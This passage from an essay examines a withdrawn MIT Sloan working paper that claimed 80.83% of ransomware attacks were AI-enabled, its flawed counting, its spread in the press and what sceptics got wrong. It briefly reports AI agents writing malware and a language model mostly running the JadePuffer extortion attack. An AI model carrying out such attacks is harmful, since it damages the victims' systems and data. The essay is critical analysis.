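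To reach that figure, they classed eight ransomware groups as "AI-enabled" and counted every attack by those groups, without examining the individual attacks. If a group had used a chatbot to polish one email, all of its attacks that year would have counted.

The total is even stranger, because it equals the number of attacks in 2024 by the ten groups in a later table in the same paper.

| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Counted towards the 80.83%? |
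|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| **Eight groups together** | **2,272** | |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| **All ten groups** | **2,811** | |

The 80.83% is therefore eight groups' share of the attacks by ten groups, and it leaves out every other ransomware gang. The later table's title also calls all ten groups "AI associated", which by the paper's method would make the share 100%. Organisations that track ransomware gangs' websites counted more than 5,000 victims in 2024. Even if the eight groups had used AI in every attack, they would account for less than half of that total.

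The data have other problems. The paper describes the incidents as coming from 2023 and 2024, but the numbers match 2024 alone. It also attributes 117 attacks in 2023 to RansomHub, a group that first appeared in February 2024.

The evidence for the labels was weak. Writing for the software security company Socket in October, Gooding (2025) pointed out that the paper never defined "AI-enabled". None of the advisories it cited from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) mentions AI. For Akira, the paper cited a web page that described the group as "poised" to begin AI-driven attacks in 2025, which is not evidence about 2024. The evidence was better for Funksec, which the security company Check Point had described as AI-powered, but that group accounts for only 2.6% of the incidents.

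### The objections and the withdrawal

Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised Anthropic's espionage report, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said that he monitored many of the groups and that the claim about them was untrue. He also objected to the paper's claim that the REvil gang used AI to set its ransom demands. None of the cited sources supported this, and REvil was operating before generative AI became popular.

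Marcus Hutchins, who also writes as MalwareTech, said he burst out laughing at the paper's title and laughed harder at its methodology. The paper gives WannaCry, the worm he stopped years before ChatGPT was released, as an example of an "AI-powered" attack.

The critics also suspected a commercial motive. The title page names two Safe Security employees, but Gooding criticised the lack of transparency about who had funded and reviewed the work. Companies pay to belong to the MIT programme's consortium and can collaborate on its working papers, which many readers wouldn't know when they saw MIT's name. The paper recommended that organisations adopt AI for managing cyber risk, which is what Safe Security sells, and it cited the company's marketing. None of this shows that anyone invented the figure to sell software, but readers needed to know it to judge the figure.

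MIT Sloan removed the paper around the end of October 2025. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* quotes Siegel's reply that he and his colleagues were working on an updated version. He said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that somebody should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare now. Those points are much easier to defend, but with the second he concedes that nobody yet had a reliable measurement, even though the paper had given a figure to two decimal places.

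No revised version seems to have appeared. In May 2026, an editor's note on MIT Sloan's rewritten article about the research, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, still said that the paper was being updated. The technology site Techzine reports that MIT also gave the article a more neutral title. The programme's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), mentions neither the withdrawal nor a new version.

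### The number outlived the paper

The claim grew stronger as it spread. The body of the paper said the incidents were "attributed to threat actors utilizing AI", while its summary said that AI "drives" 80% of attacks. In *When Ransomware Meets AI*, Sivesind (2025) told SecureWorld readers in September that AI had powered the attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Mugglehead's headline, *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says*, left out Safe Security. Both articles were still online in July 2026, about nine months after MIT removed the paper.

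The same TechRadar reporter covered the claim and its debunking in separate articles. According to Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, the second article didn't mention the first, and TechRadar hadn't added a correction to the first.

Readers of these uncorrected articles may still believe the number, and they have no reason to distrust MIT's next warning because nobody has told them the last one was wrong. Similarly, Trainor and colleagues note that nobody officially tells the public when a tornado warning turns out to be false. A speaker can therefore lose specialists' respect through alarmism but remain credible to most of the audience.

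### What the sceptics got wrong

On LinkedIn in October 2025, Beaumont wrote that he had "never seen an 'AI ransomware' incident ever", and dozens of specialists agreed. Elsewhere he went further, writing that generative AI ransomware "is not a thing". Their experience was good evidence against the claim that AI was driving four attacks in five, because people who respond to ransomware for a living could hardly have missed all of those attacks if AI's role had been obvious.

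Finding no sign of AI in an attack is weak evidence that AI played no part. *AI Security 2026* (2026), by the security company Sophos, describes how hard it is to prove that an attacker used AI. In May 2026, Sophos found an attacker using about a dozen AI agents to write malware and test it against security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules and did weeks of work in days, and the same attacker later deployed ransomware. Investigators could see the AI's role only because the attacker had left the development tools on a device they could examine. In an ordinary investigation, they might have found only the finished malware.

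JadePuffer, the extortion attack that a language model mostly carried out, followed two months later. Mishcon de Reya's *JADEPUFFER* (2026), from a British law firm, repeats Sysdig's assessment that it was the first documented ransomware operation run by an AI agent. So "not a thing" was out of date within nine months. But Beaumont's practical advice to worry about stolen passwords and unpatched systems still applied, because JadePuffer got in through a flaw that had been public since 2025.

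Gooding made a similar mistake when she wrote, in a summary of a 2025 report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, that malware using AI existed only in controlled demonstrations and wasn't an active threat. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described LameHug, malware that used a language model to generate commands during attacks on the Ukrainian government. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian group APT28. Gooding was right, however, that no evidence supported the 80% figure.

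A third sceptical argument has held up well so far. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that most cybercriminals are followers who adopt new technology only when it increases their profits. Sophos found roughly this pattern on criminal forums in 2026. Some criminals were buying access to AI models and trying to hire people to write prompts, while others dismissed AI or worried that it would take their work. Sophos also reported that fully autonomous attack campaigns remained unconfirmed at scale, even though it sells protection against AI-assisted attacks.

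The sceptics' objections to particular claims were therefore better than their generalisations. The same was true of Chris Rohlf's criticism of the GPT-4 hacking experiment. Showing that a piece of evidence is bad leaves the danger as uncertain as before. Statements such as "nobody has seen this" should also be dated, because the field changes quickly.

Dismissing a warning can be harmful. In June 2026 CISA cut the deadline for US federal agencies to patch the most dangerous flaws to three days, partly because AI had shortened the time before attacks begin. Very soon afterwards, attackers exploited a flaw in Ivanti Sentry, which controls mobile devices' access to company systems, within 24 hours of somebody publishing a proof-of-concept attack. An organisation that had dismissed warnings of faster attacks as hype, and still patched once a month, would have been exposed for weeks.

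Speakers can also avoid false alarms by being vague, as the open letter was about its "limited window". In early 2026 former officials and security experts agreed that a major AI-enabled cyberattack was coming, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble*. Without a date or a definition of "major", that prediction won't add much to their credibility even if an attack comes.

### Who loses the trust?

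An alarmist warning could reduce trust in the speaker, in everyone who resembles the speaker, in other warnings on the topic, or in all warnings about AI. The tornado research mostly concerns a single forecaster, so it can't show which of these happens. Trainor and colleagues found that people who trusted their local weather providers thought false alarms were rarer. A good reputation may therefore protect a source from the effects of its mistakes, though people may also trust forecasters more because they have noticed fewer mistakes.

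There is only scattered evidence on AI warnings. The MIT programme doesn't seem to have lost much credibility. According to its newsletter, journalists still quoted its researchers after the withdrawal, and a paper that Siegel co-wrote was a finalist for a conference award. But an organisation is unlikely to report missed invitations in its own newsletter.

There is more reason to think that distrust is directed at companies that sell security or AI. Commenters on Beaumont's post complained about many vendors' reports, not only Safe Security's. When Anthropic published its espionage report two weeks after the MIT paper came down, critics quickly suspected it was marketing. Ciaran Martin made the same complaint about "vendor exaggeration" a year later, in response to Anthropic's experiments on self-replicating models. The MIT paper may have made specialists more suspicious, but they had distrusted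 vendors for years, and the lack of indicators in Anthropic's report gave them a separate reason to doubt it.

Institutions clearly kept paying attention to AI security. Technology, security and financial companies supported the open letter of August 2026, according to IANS's *AI Defense Open Letter Highlights Critical Infrastructure Readiness Gap* (2026). In the same year, the US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) called AI a turning point for cybersecurity. But these institutions have their own reasons to pay attention, and their statements don't show whether analysts who mocked the MIT paper read the next bulletin about AI.

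Security leaders and the people who investigate attacks may also be coming to different views of the threat. In a survey of 1,100 security leaders that the security company CrowdStrike sponsored, 38% ranked AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern, although Gooding notes that the survey offered no evidence of such attacks. She published that figure in the same week that ransomware investigators were saying they had never seen a case. If alarming claims persuade the executives who set budgets but not the people who investigate attacks, a company could spend money on a threat that its own analysts have learned to ignore.
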